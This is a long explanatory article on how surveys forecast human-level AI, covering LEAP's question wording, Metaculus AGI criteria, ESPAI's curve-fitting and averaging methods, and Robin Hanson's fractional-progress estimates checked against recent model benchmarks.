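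LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher slowly with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer, and the moderate scenario lies between these two. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

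The average expert's figures were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The Institute at first reported these as probabilities, giving the rapid scenario a "23% chance". A post on the EA Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that respondents had predicted shares of a vote rather than probabilities. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning.

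The post gives a sharper example, a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted since the survey. The true figure will be close to either 0% or 100%, because volcanologists will know whether it has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might therefore reasonably answer 100%, and nobody could recover the 51% from that answer.

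A little arithmetic shows when the two quantities agree. Let *p* be a forecaster's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it were, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it were not. The share the forecaster should expect, on average, is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The expected share equals *p* for every forecaster only if *a* is 100% and *b* is zero, meaning the panel is always unanimous and right. One forecaster might give rapid progress a 25% chance (*p*), and expect 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens (*a*) and 10% to report it if it doesn't (*b*). The expected share is then 27.5%. Another forecaster might think rapid progress almost impossible but still expect 27.5% of the panel to choose that scenario. The two would give the same answer despite very different views of how likely rapid progress is.

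The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the Institute penalises the square of the error, the first forecaster should answer 27.5%. If it penalises the size of the error, the forecaster should answer 10%, the share expected in the more likely case. LEAP uses squared errors, but probably few respondents worked this out during a long survey. At least one panel member has since said he misread the question, and others may have entered their own probability of rapid progress without noticing the difference.

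A LEAP report author defended the design in the comments on the post. The method relies on a group's later judgement being better than one person's, and it gives forecasters a reason to be accurate where no objective measure exists. He also agreed that the results needed the qualifier "best matching", because a respondent can choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three without expecting everything in it to happen.

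By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its announcement *Introducing LEAP*, which publicised the result, carries the same correction. The new wording accurately describes what the survey asked but cannot show how respondents understood the question, so the 23% is weak evidence about experts' own expectations. The dispute concerns one of 18 questions and does not affect the others that asked directly for a probability or a quantity.

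The post also argued that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had to choose it, and the label "slow" might have led others to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. The report's author replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. He added that the team had tried versions that described current capabilities, but that longer surveys tire people and make their answers worse. The Institute could test whether the choice of scenarios influenced the results by giving a random part of the panel an extra scenario with almost no progress.

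LEAP's AGI question also relies on the panel, but it avoids the problem with vote shares. A majority either agrees that a qualifying system exists or does not, so a forecaster can give an ordinary probability that a majority will agree.

### Criteria strict enough to settle a question

Metaculus usually tries to settle its questions with published tests instead of opinion. Its question about a "weakly general" AI system and its question about a general one both require a single system to pass every test.

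| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a test covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
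| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |

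The page *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the easier set as tasks that a typical college-educated person could complete. The harder set is from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. About 1,900 people have made forecasts on that question, and their combined estimate is currently April 2030.

Both questions exclude a set of separate programs that share one interface. The system must be unified enough to discuss its own work, for example by explaining its reasoning on an exam problem or reporting its progress through the game. A developer could still meet this condition by training one large model on each of the four tests in turn, even if the model were not much use for anything else.

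The easier set leaves out physical work, programming and anything that takes weeks to complete. It also includes a test that few developers have a commercial reason to attempt, which is playing a video game from 1984. A company with a very capable model might never train it to do this, so the question could stay open long after a qualifying system was possible. The set also refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that has since ended, and Metaculus had to explain how it would interpret the prize's silver-medal standard.

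The harder set includes only one physical task, assembling a model car. A robot that could do this might be unable to cook a meal or care for a patient. 80,000 Hours points out that the criteria don't require a system to pursue a goal over a long period or produce new scientific insights. They also don't limit cost, so a system that needed a power station to run could qualify. However, a system must pass all four tests, so the forecast date depends on whichever test it passes last. If robotics lags behind, the forecast is largely about robotics, even though its title refers to general AI.

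Detailed criteria still leave room for judgement. *When will the first general AI system*, a prediction-market page that reproduces the rules of the harder question, gives three ways to settle it. Someone can demonstrate a system that passes every test, its developers can credibly state that it would pass, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses can decide by majority vote. Developers might well prefer a statement to a demonstration, since it takes much less effort. Forecasters therefore have to guess how willing companies will be to make such a statement and how strictly others will examine it.

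### Choices for the question-writer

A question about tasks suits someone who wants to know when AI could speed up research, because AI could do that before it could do many whole jobs. A question about occupations is better for someone planning for AI's effects on employment, and its examples are easier to picture. With either question, it helps to ask about a few difficult cases too. If respondents expect AI to master surgery later than "every task", they are not taking "every" literally. Asking about these cases after the main question keeps them from influencing its answers, while asking about them first may make people think harder. The writer can do both by randomizing the order.

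Asking for the probability of human-level AI by a fixed year works well when a decision has a deadline. A government designing pensions for people who retire in 2050, for example, needs the probability by 2050. Fixed years also let sceptics answer 0% without having to invent a date, and the forecasts are easier to score because the chosen year eventually arrives. Asking when the probability will reach a fixed level is more useful to someone who wants early warning and cares most about the 10% point. It also means the survey writer doesn't have to choose a range of years, which might steer the answers.

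When no measurement will settle whether progress was rapid, a survey writer can ask for two forecasts, though this makes the survey longer. The first is the respondent's own probability that progress will be rapid, which most readers want to know but nobody can score fairly. The second is the probability that a majority of a named panel will call progress rapid, which can be scored. If the two differ, the respondent either distrusts the panel or has misunderstood one of the questions, which is useful to know before publishing a headline.

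Published tests work best for forecasts over a few years, when the question writer can foresee which tests will still be hard and in use. For forecasts over several decades, a broad definition applied by a panel is probably safer, because the panel can ignore a test that has become irrelevant. But the panel's members and standards may change too, so forecasters need to know in advance who will decide and by what majority.

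Each extra version of a question also leaves fewer respondents per version. With 1,714 answers on HLMI, ESPAI could compare four versions and still have more than 400 people for each. LEAP began with 76 computer scientists, so four versions would leave 19 people for each, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Researchers with a small panel may do better to test the wording on a larger, cheaper sample before the survey starts.

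Even an obvious improvement to a question makes a repeated survey's results harder to compare across rounds. If the ESPAI team replaced 40 years with 50 in the HLMI question, it couldn't tell whether a later change in the forecast date came from researchers' opinions or from the new wording. For one round, it could give the new version to a random part of the sample and the old version to everyone else. The difference between the two groups would show how much the wording affects the forecasts, and later rounds could use the better question without losing the comparison with 2016.

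## Combining many answers into one date

The 2047 date for HLMI is calculated from responses to the 2023 survey, in which each respondent gave only three points on a curve of probability over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%. Other reasonable methods give different dates from the same answers.

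### From three points to a curve

The team first cleaned the data. If someone typed "2033" when the question asked for a number of years, the team changed it to 10. Some people apparently thought their three probabilities, one for each period, should add up to 100%. The team dropped those answers when the same person had also given falling probabilities in answer to another question.

What remains for each person is three pairs, each consisting of a number of years *t* and a probability *p*. Among people who named years for HLMI, for example, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. To estimate the probability at every other date, the team used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. The chance that the event has happened within *t* years is

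*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *u*ᵏ⁻¹ *e*⁻ᵘ d*u*,

where the integral runs from 0 to *t*/*θ*, and the constant Γ(*k*) makes the curve level off at 100%. The scale *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape *k* determines how it rises. For each person, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))².

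For someone who gave the three median answers above, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years fit well. The resulting curve gives about 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years.

The gamma shape adds assumptions that respondents never stated. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, which assumes that HLMI does not already exist. If *k* is 1, the chance that HLMI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before then, is the same every year. If *k* is above 1, that yearly chance starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling, and if *k* is below 1, it starts high and falls. Every gamma curve also approaches 100%, so the method assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive.

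This last assumption can change what a person's answers mean. Suppose a respondent names 10 years for a 10% chance and 30 years for 50%, but says the chance will never reach 90%. The team entered "never" as 100 million years, so a gamma curve can pass through the first two points and reach 100% by the third. It then misses the third answer by ten percentage points, which adds only 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. On that curve, HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving within about 70 years, which the respondent explicitly rejected.

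Adamczewski found many less extreme cases in the survey data. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a person's points but usually not all three. In those cases, the fitting method often matched two points closely and fitted the 10% or 90% point badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is small, but the curve's odds are hundreds of times higher than the person's. Adamczewski prefers a logarithmic penalty, which makes the difference between 90% and 99.98% count heavily. By his informal estimate, the original method fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly. But he found that changing the penalty, or using curves that pass through all three points, barely moved the combined forecast. The choice of the gamma distribution therefore matters more for describing individual forecasts than for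 the combined date for HLMI.

### Averaging the curves

With *n* respondents, the combined curve is the average of their probabilities in each year:

*F̄*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*.

The published date is the year *T* at which *F̄*(*T*) = 50%. This is a sensible forecast for someone who would pick one respondent at random and trust that person completely. It is not the date given by the median researcher, although readers could easily get that impression from summaries such as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which says the survey "puts the median at 2047".

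An example with two respondents shows how the average behaves. One thinks there is an even chance that HLMI will arrive within 10 years, and the other within 100. Both have gamma curves with *k* = 1, which are exponential curves. For a person whose median is *m* years, the formula simplifies to

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*).

The combined date is the solution of 0.5^(*t*/10) + 0.5^(*t*/100) = 1, which is about 26 years.

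| Years from now | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 32 | 89% | 20% | 55% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |
| 232 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The arithmetic mean of the two medians is 55 years, and their geometric mean, the square root of 10 × 100, is about 32 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% sooner than either, because the early forecaster's probability rises quickly and the late forecaster still gives the early years some chance.

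Averaging probabilities also limits how far a late forecaster can delay the combined date. If the second person's median were 1,000 years instead of 100, their probability at 26 years would fall from 16% to 2%, and it could never fall below zero. The combined date would move from 26 years to 49, while the average of the medians would rise from 55 years to 505. The late forecaster has much more influence on the upper part of the curve. In the original example, the early forecaster's probability reaches 90% after 33 years, but the averaged probability takes 232 years to reach it.

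The survey's combined curves have the same lopsided shape. The HLMI curve takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and another 63 to reach 80%. The FAOL curve is even flatter. In Adamczewski's recalculation by the original method, it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (the published year is 2116) and 80% in 2843. Because the FAOL curve is so flat, a change of one percentage point near its middle moves the date by at least a couple of years, so its 50% date is much less stable than the HLMI date.

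Averaging the years people name would be worse. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the few answers of "never" raise the average to about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

### The 2024 reanalysis

In December 2024 AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, with code that lets anyone try other methods. Besides using more flexible curves, he made two changes that affect the dates. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, weighting the two questions equally, and he used the median probability in each year instead of the average.

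Extreme answers affect the median less than the average. Suppose five people give HLMI probabilities of 0%, 2%, 10%, 60% and 90% by a certain year. The two high answers pull the average up to 32%, but the median is 10%. For a year some decades later, the same people might give 10%, 55%, 90%, 98% and 100%. The lowest answer then pulls the average down to 71%, while the median is 90%. The median curve therefore starts lower and finishes higher than the average curve, which makes the group look more certain about the date.

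| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 probably comes from pooling the answers to the two questions. Adamczewski notes that when he analysed the questions separately, his method gave 50% years very similar to the original ones. Taking the median has more effect at the ends of the curve. The 20% and 80% points of the pooled forecast are only 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone under the original method, even though the two questions produced very different results.

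That narrow range is a reason for caution about the median, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median improves on the average. He chose it partly because taking the median of the probabilities in each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the years at each probability. He has moderate confidence in the pooling. The 2073 date is therefore useful for checking how much the method matters, but it is not a correction of the 2047 date.

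He also considered averaging the odds with the geometric mean, which gives more weight to differences between very small probabilities. If two people give 1% and 10%, their average probability is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from the equivalent of 3.2% to 1.0%. This is attractive if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so confident. In the survey, however, many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such curve can push the combined result to the same extreme. An analyst can avoid this by capping extreme answers, but the choice of cap then largely determines the date.

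### Converting a conditional forecast

LEAP's AGI forecast needs a different calculation because the experts' median year of 2050 assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. In a separate answer, the median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

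To get the ordinary probability for a given year, multiply the conditional probability by 80%:

*P*(AGI by year *y*) = 0.8 × *P*(AGI by year *y*, if it comes before 2100).

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. For the ordinary probability to reach 50%, the conditional one must reach 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% and 75% points. If the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the date is halfway between those years:

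2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50)/(75 − 50) = 2057.5.

The experts' unconditional median year is therefore around 2057 or 2058, about seven years later than the announcement's headline year of 2050. A smooth curve through the same three points would put it roughly a year earlier, because the probability rises faster just after 2050 than just before 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, and their conditional median was 2047. If their curve has the same shape as the experts', their unconditional median would be about 2054 or 2055.

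This conversion treats the published figures as if one person had given them all, but they are separate medians. The expert in the middle on whether AGI will come may not be the expert in the middle on when. Consider a panel of three:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes | Chance by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 35% |

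The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 35%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if experts who thought AGI more likely also always expected it sooner, because the same expert would then be the median on both questions. That pattern is plausible but unlikely to hold perfectly, so 2057 is best treated as an approximation. A better method would multiply each expert's own figures first and then combine the results.

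Separate medians also hide some of the panel's uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a forecast of the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving vehicles will provide in 2030. The median 25th and 75th percentile forecasts were 8% and 35%. The team also fitted a curve to each expert's answers and averaged the curves, much as ESPAI does. The middle half of that pooled forecast was wider, from 7% to 46%, because it included disagreement between experts as well as a typical expert's own uncertainty. The AGI quartiles of 2039 and 2065 probably understate the panel's overall spread in the same way.

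### Confidence bands and disagreement

Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence band around each averaged curve. The band shows how precisely the survey has measured the average, and it would be narrow even if the researchers disagreed completely. To construct it, they repeatedly draw a sample from the existing respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average each time. The band covers the middle 95% of those averages.

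Suppose half of the respondents give HLMI a 5% chance by a certain year and the other half give it 95%. The average is 50%, though no respondent gave that figure. The band around that average would extend about four percentage points on either side with 461 respondents, as in 2022, but only about two with 1,714, as in 2023, even though respondents were just as divided. Grace and colleagues warn that the 2023 band in their chart is thinner because the sample was larger, not because the forecasts had converged.

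A narrow band helps readers judge whether a change in the average between surveys could be due to chance. Among people who named years, the shift towards earlier HLMI dates between 2022 and 2023 was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001). The band does not show how far a typical researcher is from the average, or whether the researchers as a group are right.

To show disagreement, Adamczewski replaces the band with the range containing the middle half of the individual curves. In his pooled analysis, a quarter of experts put the chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. A range containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost the whole chart. Some of this spread arises because his pool combines people who saw different wordings of the question.

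LEAP's panel answers the same questions in the same form, which removes that complication. Murphy and colleagues divide the variation in its forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts.

Across the questions in the first three rounds that let experts express uncertainty, the first part accounted for 49% of the variation and the second for 51%. Recruiting more experts would make the estimates of both parts more precise, but it would not make either part smaller.

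## Asking specialists how far their own field has come

In the surveys described so far, people mostly estimate the date or probability of a future event. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, prefers to ask about the past. He asks people who have spent at least twenty years in one branch of AI what fraction of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability it has covered in that time. A short calculation turns this fraction, the field's fractional progress, into a date, so respondents don't have to imagine general AI or name a year.

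Hanson began the blog post *AI Progress Estimate* in 2012, after giving a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. He guessed that researchers in the probability-based methods he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in two decades, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Until 2017, he asked specialists he met at talks and workshops how far their own fields had come, and added their answers to the post.

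### The calculation and the answers

If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in *T* years and keeps the same speed, the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years. The time left is

*T*/*f* − *T*.

An answer of 5% in 20 years therefore leaves 400 − 20 = 380 years, and an answer of 10% leaves 200 − 20 = 180. Hanson bases his estimate of two to four centuries on this calculation, and also uses the estimate to argue that mind uploading could come first. The formula is very sensitive when the share is small, so answering 1% instead of 2% adds a thousand years to the forecast.

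The table combines Hanson's post with the list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), and applies the formula to each answer.

| Year | Specialist | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
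| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
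| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level at the start | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
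| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Hanson asked about each field as people saw it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, he argued, people could look back and pick areas that happened to have done well. For example, many researchers in 2016 would have named deep learning as their field, but it had grown so large because it was succeeding. Someone choosing fields in 1996 would probably have picked others. Hanson's rule removes some of this bias, though he could only question people whose field had survived long enough for them to spend twenty years in it.

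The sample is small and informal. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, listed "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" in a review of AI forecasts as an example of respondents not selected by objective criteria. Most fields also have only one respondent, and where there are two, they often disagree. Cardie's answer puts human-level language 80 years away, and Kautz's puts it 180 years away. Faltings thought machines had passed people at constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that breaks none of a set of rules, as in timetabling) by the early 1990s. Kautz thought they had matched people by the mid-1990s and passed them since. Rossi, who works on almost the same subject, thought it had come a tenth of the way to human level and was slowing down. They may have agreed about what the programs could do but disagreed about the field's goal. Producing a timetable from a written set of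 rules is much easier than working out the rules from a manager's complaints.

### Why the larger survey gave earlier dates

The 2016 ESPAI included a version of Hanson's question. Respondents stated which AI area they had worked in longest, how many years they had worked in it, and what share of the distance to human level the area had covered since they started. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the formula to both sets of answers and counted the years from 2020.

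| Respondents | Number of answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's specialists | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| ESPAI 2016, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| ESPAI 2016, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| ESPAI 2016, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| ESPAI 2016, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a 5% answer given in 2012, which implies 400 years in total, minus the 20 already past and the 8 between 2012 and 2020. AI Impacts left out four of the 111 ESPAI answers, from respondents who said their field had already covered the whole distance. This makes the ESPAI medians slightly too late as estimates for the typical field.

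Experience clearly makes a large difference to the result, but the most experienced group had only eight people, so the size of the difference is imprecise. AI Impacts suggests this may be because most of the progress is recent or because newcomers overrate the progress they have seen.

Under the first explanation, both groups can be right about the past. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 15% in the next five. Someone who was there for all twenty years reports 20%, which implies 80 more years at the same average pace. Someone who arrived for the last five reports 15 of the 95 points that remained, or about 16%, which implies about 27 more years. The newcomer's forecast is better unless the recent pace was a temporary burst.

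Veterans' longer waits may also come from the formula itself. If people name roughly the same share however long they have been in a field, the formula gives longer waits to those with more experience. For example, people with 5, 15 and 22 years' experience who answered 15%, 14% and 13% respectively would produce waits of about 24, 88 and 143 years from 2020, which are almost exactly the medians in the table. If something like this happened, the answers measure how long people have worked more than how far their fields have come.

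The 2023 survey somewhat supports this suspicion, because people who had worked longer in their field did not give significantly different dates when asked directly about HLMI. If they saw obstacles that put human-level AI a century further away, their direct forecasts would probably be later too.

Grace and colleagues repeated the fractional-progress question in 2023, when the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for a 50% chance of HLMI when they asked directly. They describe dividing the years worked by the share of progress made in that time, but don't mention subtracting the years already worked. If they didn't subtract them, the remaining wait implied by the answers would be shorter than 19 years.

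### Hanson's defence

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepted that researchers usually name dates 40 or 50 years away when asked directly. He did not put much trust in those dates, because the same people give much later ones when asked about jobs.

Hanson's explanation comes from construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. People thinking about something abstract and distant rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, while people concentrating on a particular case notice the difficulties. Hanson compared this to the difference between predicting a happy marriage in general and predicting whether a particular relationship will survive the next week. A question about AI as a whole invites abstract thinking, but a researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty years knows which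 remain unsolved.

Hanson also argued that experience changes how people react to an impressive result. A newcomer who sees AlphaGo win may conclude that machines will soon do everything, just as some people in the 1960s expected of machines that could master chess. A veteran can list the simplifications that made Go manageable. Hanson added that most innovation comes in many small steps, so a field that has taken decades to get halfway is unlikely to cover the other half in the next five years.

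The part about abstract thinking fits the evidence on wording, where respondents gave earlier dates for "every task" than for some difficult tasks. But it also predicts that ESPAI respondents would give later dates when asked about their own fields than when asked about HLMI, and they didn't. In 2016 the median answers to both questions implied 2056, and in 2023 the question about their own fields gave the earlier date. Hanson could reply that few of these people had twenty years' experience, but his case would then depend heavily on his own acquaintances and eight ESPAI respondents.

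He said the method works only while researchers have problems, tools and incentives similar to those of the past. In 2019 he thought they still did, and that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones.

### Speed, distance and the typical field

The formula assumes a constant speed, but most ESPAI respondents (67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023) said progress was faster in the second half of their time in the field. No more than 18% said the opposite in any year. If the acceleration continues, the projected dates are too late. Hanson's sample was more divided. Among the nine people whose view of the pace is known, AI Impacts counted four who saw acceleration, three who saw no change and two who saw a slowdown.

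A steady speed is especially doubtful because the computing power available to AI researchers rose roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson's first survey. If that growth helped produce the 5%, extending the trend for 372 years means extending the growth in computing power too, to a total factor of about 10⁵⁶. Nobody could build such computers, and evolution produced human brains with far less computation. Critics of the estimate conclude that a field must cover the last part of the distance much faster than the first. Their argument is weaker if researchers mainly lack ideas, because more computing power would then not have helped much. And if computing power did drive progress, a slowdown in its growth would delay human-level AI.

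The share of the distance covered depends on the scale, which Hanson's question doesn't specify. If an ability doubles every two years and has to become 1,024 times greater to match people, it will be 32 times greater after ten years. The field has then covered 3% of the distance if progress is measured by the ability itself, and the formula predicts another 320 years. It has covered half the distance if progress is measured in doublings, and the formula correctly predicts another ten years. For something like analogical reasoning, there may be no natural scale. Specialists also have to judge the full distance to human level, although Hanson said in the interview that nobody has a good sense of how much research remains.

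Even perfect forecasts for every field would not give a date for general AI. AI Impacts assumes that general AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. HLMI requires machines to do every task, which suggests waiting for the slowest field instead. But Grace and colleagues point out that some fields are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and others are goals, such as speech recognition. If one method succeeds at everything, general AI could arrive while most other methods are still far from human level. They conclude that no particular share of fields corresponds to general AI, though they would be surprised if most fields reached human level much earlier or later than general AI arrived.

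In ESPAI, people who named a broad area such as machine learning gave answers implying a median wait of 32 years from 2020, while those who named a narrow area gave answers implying 44. Respondents again expected the general achievement sooner than the specific ones, although machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its parts do.

### What has happened in the fields

At a constant speed, Cardie's answer would put language about 33% of the way to human level by 2026, and Kautz's would put it at 15%. Both figures are far too low, since language models now translate, summarise, answer open-ended questions and follow complicated written instructions across thousands of subjects. The demonstration that impressed Hanson most at the 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges considered 27% of its sentences true and 8% relevant to the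 main event. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), Leet, Menon and colleagues had a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, watch footage of robots from three cameras and grade how far each had got with its task. Kautz had noticed language research speeding up by 2016, so his description of the trend was more accurate than the constant-speed forecast based on his 10% estimate.

Mitchell's 5% for analogical reasoning implies about 8.5% by 2026. Her early work included a program for letter-string puzzles, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and works out how another should change. In 2024, she and a colleague found that GPT-4 and its predecessors did much worse on these puzzles when the alphabet was unfamiliar. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five models with a scrambled alphabet, so that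 memorised sequences would be of little use. If the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z, for example, replacing the last letter of "m q a" with its successor gives "m q t". GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the easier set and 97% of the harder one, for which an earlier study had recorded a human score of 51.5%. The weakest model, GLM-5.3, scored 29.5% on the harder set.

Letter strings are a small part of analogy, however. Mitchell's group also uses ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared people with three models on these puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% when given the grids as numbers, and people solved 73% when shown them as pictures. When o3 was given pictures, it solved 6%, or 29% if it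 could write and run code.

The team also asked for the rule behind each answer. When o3 received the puzzles as numbers and had access to code, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, such as one based on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours. The figure for people was about 7%, although the team could not classify roughly a fifth of their rules. A model that relies on unintended patterns may fail when the puzzle changes slightly.

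Models are similarly inconsistent on newer puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. They tested only models that anyone can download, so the strongest commercial systems may do considerably better. Mitchell underestimated the speed of progress, since machines have improved by much more than 3.5 percentage points since 2012. Her view that human-level analogy was a long way off in 2012 looks more reasonable, and the picture puzzles suggest that part of that distance remained in 2025.

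Grasping has stayed difficult for longer. Leet and colleagues gave nine general-purpose models control of a real two-armed robot, with up to 40 actions per attempt. Most of the tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, would be trivial for a person. Three of the better models, including GPT-6 Astra, closed the gripper on nothing in 32–39% of their attempts to grasp an object, and two weaker ones did so in about 60%. With credit for partial progress, the best models averaged scores of 45–48% on the tasks. In 180 attempts at standing up two bottles, the models got one bottle upright six times and never both.

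Record scores on these tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't last on a scale that ends at 100%, and four months is short, but it suggests that Dollar's "under 1%" in twenty years is a poor guide to the future. Dollar had noticed acceleration, which the formula doesn't account for. The experiment also provides little evidence about robots with software designed specifically for grasping, which are closer to what he studied. His judgement that grasping was far from human level still looks right, but the forecast of another two thousand years is probably wrong.

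Husfeldt's figure for explanation is the hardest to check. He put progress at under 0.5% in twenty years, a rate at which machines would need about four thousand years to explain themselves as well as people do. Models now explain their answers in plain language, and Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's answer in over 90% of the cases they examined. This is more than one would expect from a field that had made almost no progress, but a rule can fit an answer without being the reason for it. Husfeldt's estimate was wrong if he meant explanations that sound clear to a human reader, but if he meant a true account of how the machine reached its decision, he may still be right that most of the work remains.

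The estimate for constraint satisfaction has held up, since programs such as airline crew schedulers were already beating human planners in the 1990s. Meese's 5% is hard to score because he studies human vision and may have been judging how well scientists understand it. Shanahan gave 10% for knowledge representation, a field whose researchers traditionally wrote facts and rules in formal languages that a program could reason with. Language models instead get much of their knowledge from text. Shanahan may have judged the progress of the older approach correctly, but a specialist's estimate of one approach cannot predict when another will overtake it.

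## Checking forecasts of narrow skills against what happened

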